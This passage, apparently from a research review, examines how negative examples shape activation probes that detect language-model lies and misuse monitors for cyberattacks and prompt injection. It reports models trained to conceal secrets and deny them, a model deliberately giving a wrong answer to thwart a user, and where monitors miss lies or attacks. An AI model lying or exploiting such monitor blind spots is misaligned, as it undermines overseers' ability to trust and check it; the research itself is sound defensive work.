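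- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". The false answer obeys and the true one doesn't.

The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with the false answers as the positives.

| Training contrast | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
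|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with an incentive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Two replies in one context (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
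| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes and no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| True and false statements with forced-opposite answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Putting both answers after the persona prompt lowered the Goldowsky-Dill probe's score from 0.862 to 0.438 and the "Did you lie?" probe's from 0.901 to 0.328. The persona caused this drop, not the fact that the model would not have given half of the answers after that prompt. When Von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, half were again unnatural, but the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.819 and the "Did you lie?" probe 0.991.

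On instruction compliance, every existing probe except one ranked the answers largely backwards. The exception, a direction from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956. That direction probably just points the wrong way, since it scored 0.196 on the personas' own prompts and 0.000 on persona belief.

Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to likelihood and compliance helps explain the probes' failures with a shared persona, where the true answer is both unlikely and against instructions. Their own figures only partly support this. The DolusChat probe had the worst compliance score, 0.032, but the best shared-persona score of any existing probe, 0.901. Evidently, a probe can treat wrong brackets as a sign of lying without doing the same when a flat-earther persona gives a true answer. Using the right brackets is a narrow form of compliance, and a formatting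 mistake may leave traces in the activations that breaking character doesn't.

The failures also vary by model. Probes trained on the same DolusChat data scored 0.989 on compliance on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. When a contrast leaves a confound in place, how much the probe relies on it depends on how the network represents the confound and the target feature.

### Making the false answer obey

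To remove the confounds, von Klinski and colleagues added forced-opposite examples to the true and false statements. A system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled dishonest. In these examples the lie follows the instruction, and the models give it more than 99% of the probability. The true answers correspond to the honest replies that break instructions in the earlier three-coordinate example.

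A simple model shows why a minority of forced-opposite pairs can be enough. Let the first coordinate be truth and the second obedience. In an ordinary pair, the true reply is at (1, 1) and the false one at (−1, −1), so their difference is (2, 2), which mixes truth and obedience equally. In a forced-opposite pair, the true reply disobeys and the false one obeys, so they are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and their difference is (2, −2). Forced-opposite questions made up a third of the training data. With that share, the difference in means is (2, 0.67), and its cosine with truth is 0.95, compared with 0.71 for ordinary pairs alone. The maximum-margin direction for the same mixture lies exactly along the truth axis.

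The new probe scored 0.976 with a shared persona and 1.000 on all three confound tests. The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance were nearly guaranteed, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to break those two links. The persona results are better evidence, since nothing in the training data resembles a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probe also did well on the other models, scoring 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4, but it scored only 0.693 for the British wizard on Gemma 3.

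Not all of this improvement comes from the new examples. Von Klinski and colleagues started from an older probe for true and false statements and changed one thing at a time on Llama:

| Change | Shared persona | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older probe, read at the last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Read at the token that ends the reply | 0.898 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
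| Add chat format | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Add forced-opposite answers | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain on shared personas came from moving the probe to the end of the reply, a change that doesn't involve negatives. The forced-opposite answers added 0.09 on shared personas and accounted for almost all of the gain on compliance. They probably mattered far more on Gemma 4, where the chat-format probe without them scored 0.215 with a shared persona and the full version scored 0.988, though the full version also has one extra topic.

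One failure on Gemma 4 remains unexplained. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 with a shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are confounds they haven't found. One untested explanation is that a model playing a persona also answers the follow-up question as that persona. For a flat-earther, the lie would be the claim that the Earth is round. The test with Nora could miss this because the model has no need to speak for her.

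*Telling FIBS* (2026) breaks a different link, between deception in one reply and deception in the next, on a much larger scale. Most of its 163,016 transcripts, which come from 28 sources, extend an existing conversation with a follow-up question. The dataset includes all four combinations of honest and deceptive first and second replies, so a probe can't classify the second reply by whether the model lied in the first.

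### Lies and honest denials in the same words

A lie can have the same wording as an honest reply. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest replies by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, includes a set in which models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The reply "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model knows the answer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail to generalize from one type of lie in this collection to another, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

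Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried to detect these denials with a direction computed by subtracting the average activation of honest characters from that of deceptive ones. An existing version of this direction scored 0.148 in an early layer of Llama 3.3 70B. None of its deceptive characters pretended to be ignorant, so Al Zami and colleagues added some who did, along with new honest characters. The new direction scored 0.912 in the middle layer.

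Most of that score came from the wording. Nearly all the lies in this set are denials and few of the honest answers are, so flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking at any activations. A direction built from the new characters alone flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know. Half of the honest characters used to build it didn't know the answers and said so, but all of the lying characters denied knowledge. By the formula for the difference in means, about half of the wording component therefore remains.

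When Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", the main persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72. These scores are not clearly better than chance, because the top 2.5% of random directions score above 0.733 on the same replies. Random directions can presumably score this high because the lies and the honest denials answer questions on different subjects.

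They then built a contrast in which the wording of the reply can't separate lies from honest denials. They inserted the same denials after 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The wording therefore cancels out, as the facts do in the Goldowsky-Dill design. On identical denials, the resulting direction scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above what random directions reach. It was barely above that level in Qwen and below it in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

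With better matching, the direction generalized less well across kinds of lie. It averaged 0.825 over five kinds in Llama, compared with 0.899 for the persona direction. It also detects whether the model knows an answer, which indicates a lie only when the model denies knowing it. The matching is also incomplete, because the two groups of questions differ in subject and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. On Llama's identical denials, an ordinary instruction-pair probe at the same layer scored 0.779, which is not clearly worse than the better-matched direction.

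### Lies that come from training

All these contrasts get their positive examples from prompting, inserted text or role-play. Cooney and colleagues tested whether the resulting probes would catch a model that has learned to lie. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female or a habit of inventing citations. Each model states its secret in its written reasoning and denies it in its answer, which is evidence that it knows the answer is false.

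The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies in the original models to 0.52 on the trained lies, where 0.5 is guessing. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The AUROCs fell less, from 0.91 and 0.87 respectively to 0.75 for both probes. The probes still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold was wrong for these conversations. Cooney and colleagues had set it to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

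To separate the effect of training from that of the subject matter, they gave the original models a prompt with the same secret about the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on these prompted models, at 0.85, so training probably caused its decline. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was near chance even on the prompted models, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without the training.

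### Whether deception is one thing

Perhaps no set of negatives could isolate deception if researchers can't agree on what it is. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the fullest account of the disagreement. They want to detect strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. A bluffing poker player does this, but an opossum playing dead is only acting on instinct. They argue that many supposed lies by language models may be closer to the opossum's behavior.

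Cooney and colleagues use a broader definition, on which a model lies if it says something that it believes to be false at the time. Von Klinski and colleagues ask only whether the statement contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The three definitions disagree about quite simple cases:

| Case | Contradicts the assistant's usual belief | The model believes it false at the time | Strategic deception |
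|---|---|---|---|
| A model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini, told that it is the model Qwen, says it is Qwen | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| A model gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question, then says it did so on purpose | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model misleads a buyer using only true statements | No | No | Yes |

The second and third rows come from experiments by Smith and colleagues. They found it very hard to convince Gemini that it was not Qwen, which suggests that the prompt had changed what it believed. When a prompt gave it a more far-fetched role, asking it to stop role-playing almost always worked. In the third case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong letter as instructed, then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan to build a bioweapon. It probably did not mean to deceive, since it disclosed its aim.

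The disagreement shows that the right negatives depend on the definition, so one probe can't satisfy everyone. The flat-earther is a positive for von Klinski and colleagues, but may be one of the most useful negatives for someone who wants to detect only strategic deception. The objection that no definition can work fails for "contradicts the assistant's usual belief", which is clear enough to label thousands of answers and also specifies the negatives: true answers from the same persona to the same questions. A probe trained on statements about cities and chemical symbols picked out the false answers with an AUROC of 0.976.

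It is much stronger against strategic deception, where even the positives are hard to label. Labeling one requires knowing what the model believes and what it wants, and a prompt meant to give it a reason to lie may instead change its beliefs or start a role-play. Without agreed positives, nobody can build negatives that match them in everything except the deception. Smith and colleagues consider detecting known falsehoods instead, perhaps by questioning a model afterward and checking whether it believes its answers. This would make positives easier to collect, but the same doubts about role-play and changed beliefs would remain, and the method would miss a model that misleads with true statements unless the questions led it to lie.

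They add that clear labels might not be enough. A probe generalises only if different acts of deception produce a common pattern in the activations. In the extreme case of a model that looks up every reply in a giant table, some replies would be deceptive, but the model would retrieve them in the same way as the honest ones.

Natarajan and colleagues offer some evidence that deception in real models is more than one thing but fewer than 16. The scores of their 16 type-specific probes fell into three groups, one of which contained only the probe for faked sources. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, ranked replies in nearly the same order. Natarajan and colleagues take the differences between test sets as a sign that deception has several mechanisms. But an instruction pair can also suit a test set because the two share a confound, such as whether the prompt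 asked for the lie. Distinguishing these explanations would require type-specific probes trained on data in which lying does not always coincide with obeying.

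## Negative examples in monitors for real traffic

Almost everything people send to a deployed language model is harmless. A misuse monitor must therefore avoid flagging both ordinary prompts and the much rarer harmless prompts that look like misuse. Deception probes that flag innocent fiction fail on similar look-alikes. A monitor can also fail on ordinary prompts, which are so numerous that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

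### Benign data in the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on a user's prompt and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on their findings when it deployed such probes in Gemini products. They used four kinds of benign data:

| Benign data | Contents | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Samples of coding and chat traffic, plus data from Gemini's post-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
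| Short hard negatives | Security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic conversations about security that seem to be building towards an attack but never turn malicious | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long random traffic | Ordinary coding questions placed before or after whole code repositories, over 900,000 tokens on average | No | No | Yes |

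Kramár and colleagues deliberately made their training, validation and test sets differ, and no prompt appears in more than one of them. The training traffic came from one Google product, and the validation and test traffic came from another. The ordinary validation prompts exclude coding, while the ordinary test prompts are all about coding.

To choose a threshold, they minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2, so one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare in real traffic and they could accept an occasional false alarm on a hard negative. The validation data contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affected the final test score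 but not the threshold.

The probes differ mainly in how they combine information from separate tokens into one score for the prompt. The table shows the share of each kind of benign prompt that each of five probes flagged, and the share of long attacks that each missed.

| How the probe combines tokens | Ordinary prompts | Short hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives | Long traffic | Long attacks missed |
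|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| The same, with long examples in training | 0.6% | 7.0% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The probe that relies on the highest-scoring tokens looks acceptable on short prompts but flags 82% of long ones, because a long prompt gives it far more chances to make a mistake. If each harmless token had an independent two-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.2% of the time, and a million-token prompt 86% of the time. Averaging can instead miss a short attack, because the attack barely changes the average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens.

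Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Their evidence for the architecture is stronger. Only one comparison in their main results changes the training data but keeps the architecture the same. Adding long examples to the weighted-average probe's training data cut missed long attacks from 88% to 1%, but training took 22 times the resources. The ten-token window did nearly as well when trained only on short examples.

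No comparison removes the hard negatives from training, so we can't tell how much they helped. They are also difficult for a different kind of classifier: Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as the monitor, flagged 14% of the short ones and 20% of the multi-turn ones. The multi-turn percentages are all multiples of 1/61, so that test set apparently has only 61 conversations, and a difference of three percentage points is only two conversations.

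### Look-alikes from a single source

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe trained on one collection of look-alikes can handle others. The test was part of a study of whether probes still work on a model's successors. The training data came from XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts, many of which use the same words. For example, one prompt asks about killing a computer process and its counterpart asks about killing a person.

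On types of XSTest prompt that the probes had not seen, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 across four base models. Tsatsos then trained on all of XSTest and tested the probes on prompts from two other collections. At the default threshold, where the probe gives equal odds of safe and unsafe, they flagged

- 59% to 81% of toxic prompts from OR-Bench
- 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign
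- 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

The AUROC for separating the two kinds of OR-Bench prompt was between 0.67 and 0.84. A text-only classifier reached 0.64, so for some models the activations added little.

The difference-in-means formula suggests how this can happen. Suppose three coordinates measure harm, alarming words and sensitive subject matter. Harmful prompts are at (1, 1, 1), and the look-alikes in training, which are mostly about mundane things such as computer processes, are at (0, 1, 0). Subtracting gives (1, 0, 1), a direction that gives no weight to alarming words but still gives weight to sensitive subjects. Harmful prompts score 2 and the training look-alikes score 0, so a natural threshold is 1. Harmless questions about sensitive subjects, at (0, 1, 1), score exactly 1, so with some scatter the monitor would flag about half of them. Ordinary instructions, at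 (0, 0, 0), score 0, so testing on them would not reveal the problem.

If these harmless questions make up half the negatives, the direction becomes (1, 0, 0.5), and its cosine with harm rises from 0.71 to 0.89. A single source of hard negatives therefore removes the confounds its creators anticipated but leaves others in place. Tsatsos didn't identify which features caused the false alarms or train a probe on ordinary negatives for comparison, so XSTest's look-alikes may have helped a good deal without being enough.

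### When one kind of example can replace another

Whether a researcher needs many kinds of example depends on the property. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The first two have four test distributions each and the third has six. Each distribution is a different kind of conversation; the high-stakes ones include medical transcripts and records of a model using software tools.

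Checkervarty had language models write up to 590 training examples per set, and measured how many a probe on Gemma 3 27B needed to reach half of its eventual improvement. The table gives medians for training on the same kind of conversation as the test and for training on a mixture of kinds. It also gives results for training without the kind used in the test.

| Property | Examples needed, same kind | Examples needed, mixture | Improvement left without the matching kind | AUROC on other kinds, generated examples | AUROC on other kinds, real examples |
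|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 | 0.59 |

All three properties are about equally easy to learn from examples of the right kind. Nearly every example in a mixture is useful for learning to detect high-stakes situations, because one kind can replace another, but most are of little use for any one test of instruction-following. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in data needs between instruction-following and the other two properties to this difference (66% with real examples).

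A likely reason is that a reply can fail to follow an instruction in very different ways, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again. A probe trained only on real refusals was near chance on every other kind of failure. A dangerous operation and a conversation about self-harm may have more in common in a model's activations than these failures do, since both involve serious consequences.

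The angles between directions don't reveal this difference. For all three properties, the difference in means for one kind of conversation was nearly perpendicular to that for another. Suppose the differences in means for two kinds are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), which have a cosine of 0.10. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, the small component they share is enough for the direction from one kind to separate the classes in the other with an AUROC of 0.99. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the AUROC is only 0.67, although each direction still works almost perfectly on its own kind.

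Checkervarty also offers a rule for estimating, before any real traffic is available, how many times more examples a mixture needs than a single kind:

ratio ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Here K is the number of kinds and T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. If T is 1, examples of one kind can replace all the others and the ratio is 1. If T is 0.5, each kind needs its own examples and the ratio is K. The rule's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 12 of the 14 distributions with real examples, and for 8 of 13 with generated ones. Each new kind added both positives and negatives, so these experiments don't show how much variety the negatives alone need.

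### Many negatives and few positives

For rare kinds of misbehaviour, a developer may have thousands of negative examples and only a handful of positive ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra negatives are worth using. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using either equal numbers of positives and negatives or all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

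With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

More negatives should make a probe more precise, just as a larger ν (the number of noise samples per data sample) makes noise-contrastive estimation more precise. With five positives, going from 5 negatives to 1,750 raises ν from 1 to 350 and reduces the sampling covariance of the difference in means from 0.40Σ to 0.20Σ, where Σ is the covariance within each class. With 100 positives, going from 100 negatives to 1,750 reduces it from 0.02Σ to about 0.01Σ. The extra negatives remove nearly half the variance in both cases, but with 100 positives the variance was already small. Most of Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes were not difference-in-means probes, so this is only a rough guide to their results.

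A large ν also lowers a classifier's log-odds by log ν, which is 5.9 when ν is 350. Giving both classes the same total weight in training prevented this shift in the linear probes.

A thousand more emails make the contrast between spam and ordinary email more precise but add no information about other kinds of message. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra emails lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3 percentage points with few positive examples and by 6 with many.

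### The threshold and the base rate

A probe's direction determines how it ranks prompts and its threshold determines which ones raise an alarm, so the two need different evidence. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six outside datasets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases. The mean AUROC was above 0.91. With a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes cases, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones.

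Suppose one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes. Among a million conversations, the probe catches 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 false alarms. Only 4% of its alarms are correct, compared with 98% on a balanced test set. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of traffic that has the property, t is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, f would have to be 0.043%. A thousand benign test prompts can't confirm a rate that low, because on average they would produce less than one false alarm. It would take about 7,000 without a single false alarm to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

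Those prompts also have to resemble the traffic. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a monitor that the company Reflection AI trained on more than 50,000 conversations, over half of them from deployment. It is a small recurrent network that reads activations token by token. They set its thresholds to flag at most 1% or at most 5% of benign validation conversations, then left them unchanged:

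| Benign test data | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Cybersecurity requests | 2.00% | 5.73% |

At the same threshold, the monitor flags security requests 10 to 22 times as often as coding sessions, so its false-alarm rate depends on the mix of traffic. A company that chose the threshold using only security requests would set it higher than coding sessions require and miss more attacks.

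In the Gemini figures, the probe with the ten-token window flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short hard negatives. If short hard negatives made up 1% of benign traffic, ordinary prompts would still cause about nine in ten false alarms. Short hard negatives would have to make up more than 9% of benign traffic to cause most false alarms.

In principle, arithmetic can correct a probe's output for the base rate. A probe trained with equal weight on both classes gives the log-odds for a balanced population. If the property occurs once in a thousand conversations, the true log-odds are lower by log 999, or 6.9. But this correction works only if the negatives in traffic have the same distribution as those in training. Tsatsos found that a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, so a threshold can transfer badly even between two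 test collections. Training the probes on the XSTest prompts may have inflated their scores on those prompts and exaggerated the gap.

Real traffic contains some unlabelled positives. They are too few to change the direction much, but they have a much larger effect on a threshold set from that traffic. In the example above, a probe with a true false-alarm rate of 0.043% raises 430 false alarms and 430 correct ones. If nobody checks the flagged conversations, all 860 count as false alarms, so the rate appears to be 0.086% and the developer may raise the threshold unnecessarily.

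How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. McKenzie et al. and Kramár et al. both recommend passing uncertain cases to a larger language model. A false alarm then uses some extra computation, and the user may never notice it.

### Matched or traffic-like negatives

The clearest comparison of matched and unmatched negatives comes from work on prompt injection. In this attack, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that the usual training data takes its negatives from other moments of the same attacked conversations. Injections arrive at predictable points and lengthen the text, so a classifier given only message counts and text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without the model's activations.

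They then added two types of matched negative. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. The table gives the median share of harmless cases that the probes flagged at the default threshold, across six models and in applications that the training data covered. The harmless instructions are sentences meant for a person, not the agent, such as a reminder to bring a laptop. No probe was trained on them.

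| Negatives added to the usual data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Clean data from other moments | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

The amount of clean data was the same whether it came from the same moment as the attack or from other moments, so the matching made the difference. Adding every moment of the clean conversations worked about as well as adding only the matched moments, because it included them. Broad data can therefore replace matched data if it contains the matched examples.

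A random sample of benign traffic usually won't contain many of the rare prompts that resemble attacks. If one benign prompt in a thousand resembles an attack, a random sample the size of the ordinary training set for the Gemini probes (1,206 prompts) would contain about one, so someone has to look for such prompts or write them.

Matched negatives helped less when the harmless text came in a different format. The probe with all the additions flagged 11% of harmless look-alikes in the format it had learned to discount, but 49% in two formats that had appeared in training only as attacks. Without the matched negatives, the rate in those two formats was 92%, so part of the benefit carried over.

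A realistic threshold reduces the advantage of matched negatives on ordinary traffic. At the default threshold, the usual probe sent 315,000 of every million pieces of text to a second check, and the probe trained with matched negatives sent 74,000. When the thresholds were set to flag 1% of normal text in the training applications, the two probes needed about the same number of checks. The usual probe still flagged 22% of look-alikes, compared with 2% for the matched-negative probe, although part of that gap may arise because Kale and Vishwanath trained the two probes differently. The value of matched negatives depends on how common look-alikes are in a product's traffic, which a simulated benchmark like theirs can't show.

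Raising the threshold is a poor substitute for a better direction. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that a trained injection detector caught just 36.9% of attacks when its threshold was raised until only about 5% of hard negatives caused false alarms. It missed so many because attacks and hard negatives had overlapping scores. Some of the misses may also have occurred because those attacks came from a different collection than the training data.

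The best argument for negatives that resemble real traffic is that they can expose confounds nobody anticipated. McKenzie and colleagues had removed training examples that a word-counting classifier could sort too easily, yet their probe still flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit. It stopped flagging the message when the word "emergency" was removed. Adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of data the probe would face improved its performance, although half of those were positives. In a more extreme case, one probe flagged 82% of Kramár and colleagues' long prompts, which contained only ordinary coding questions and public code that nobody would think of as look-alikes for a cyberattack.
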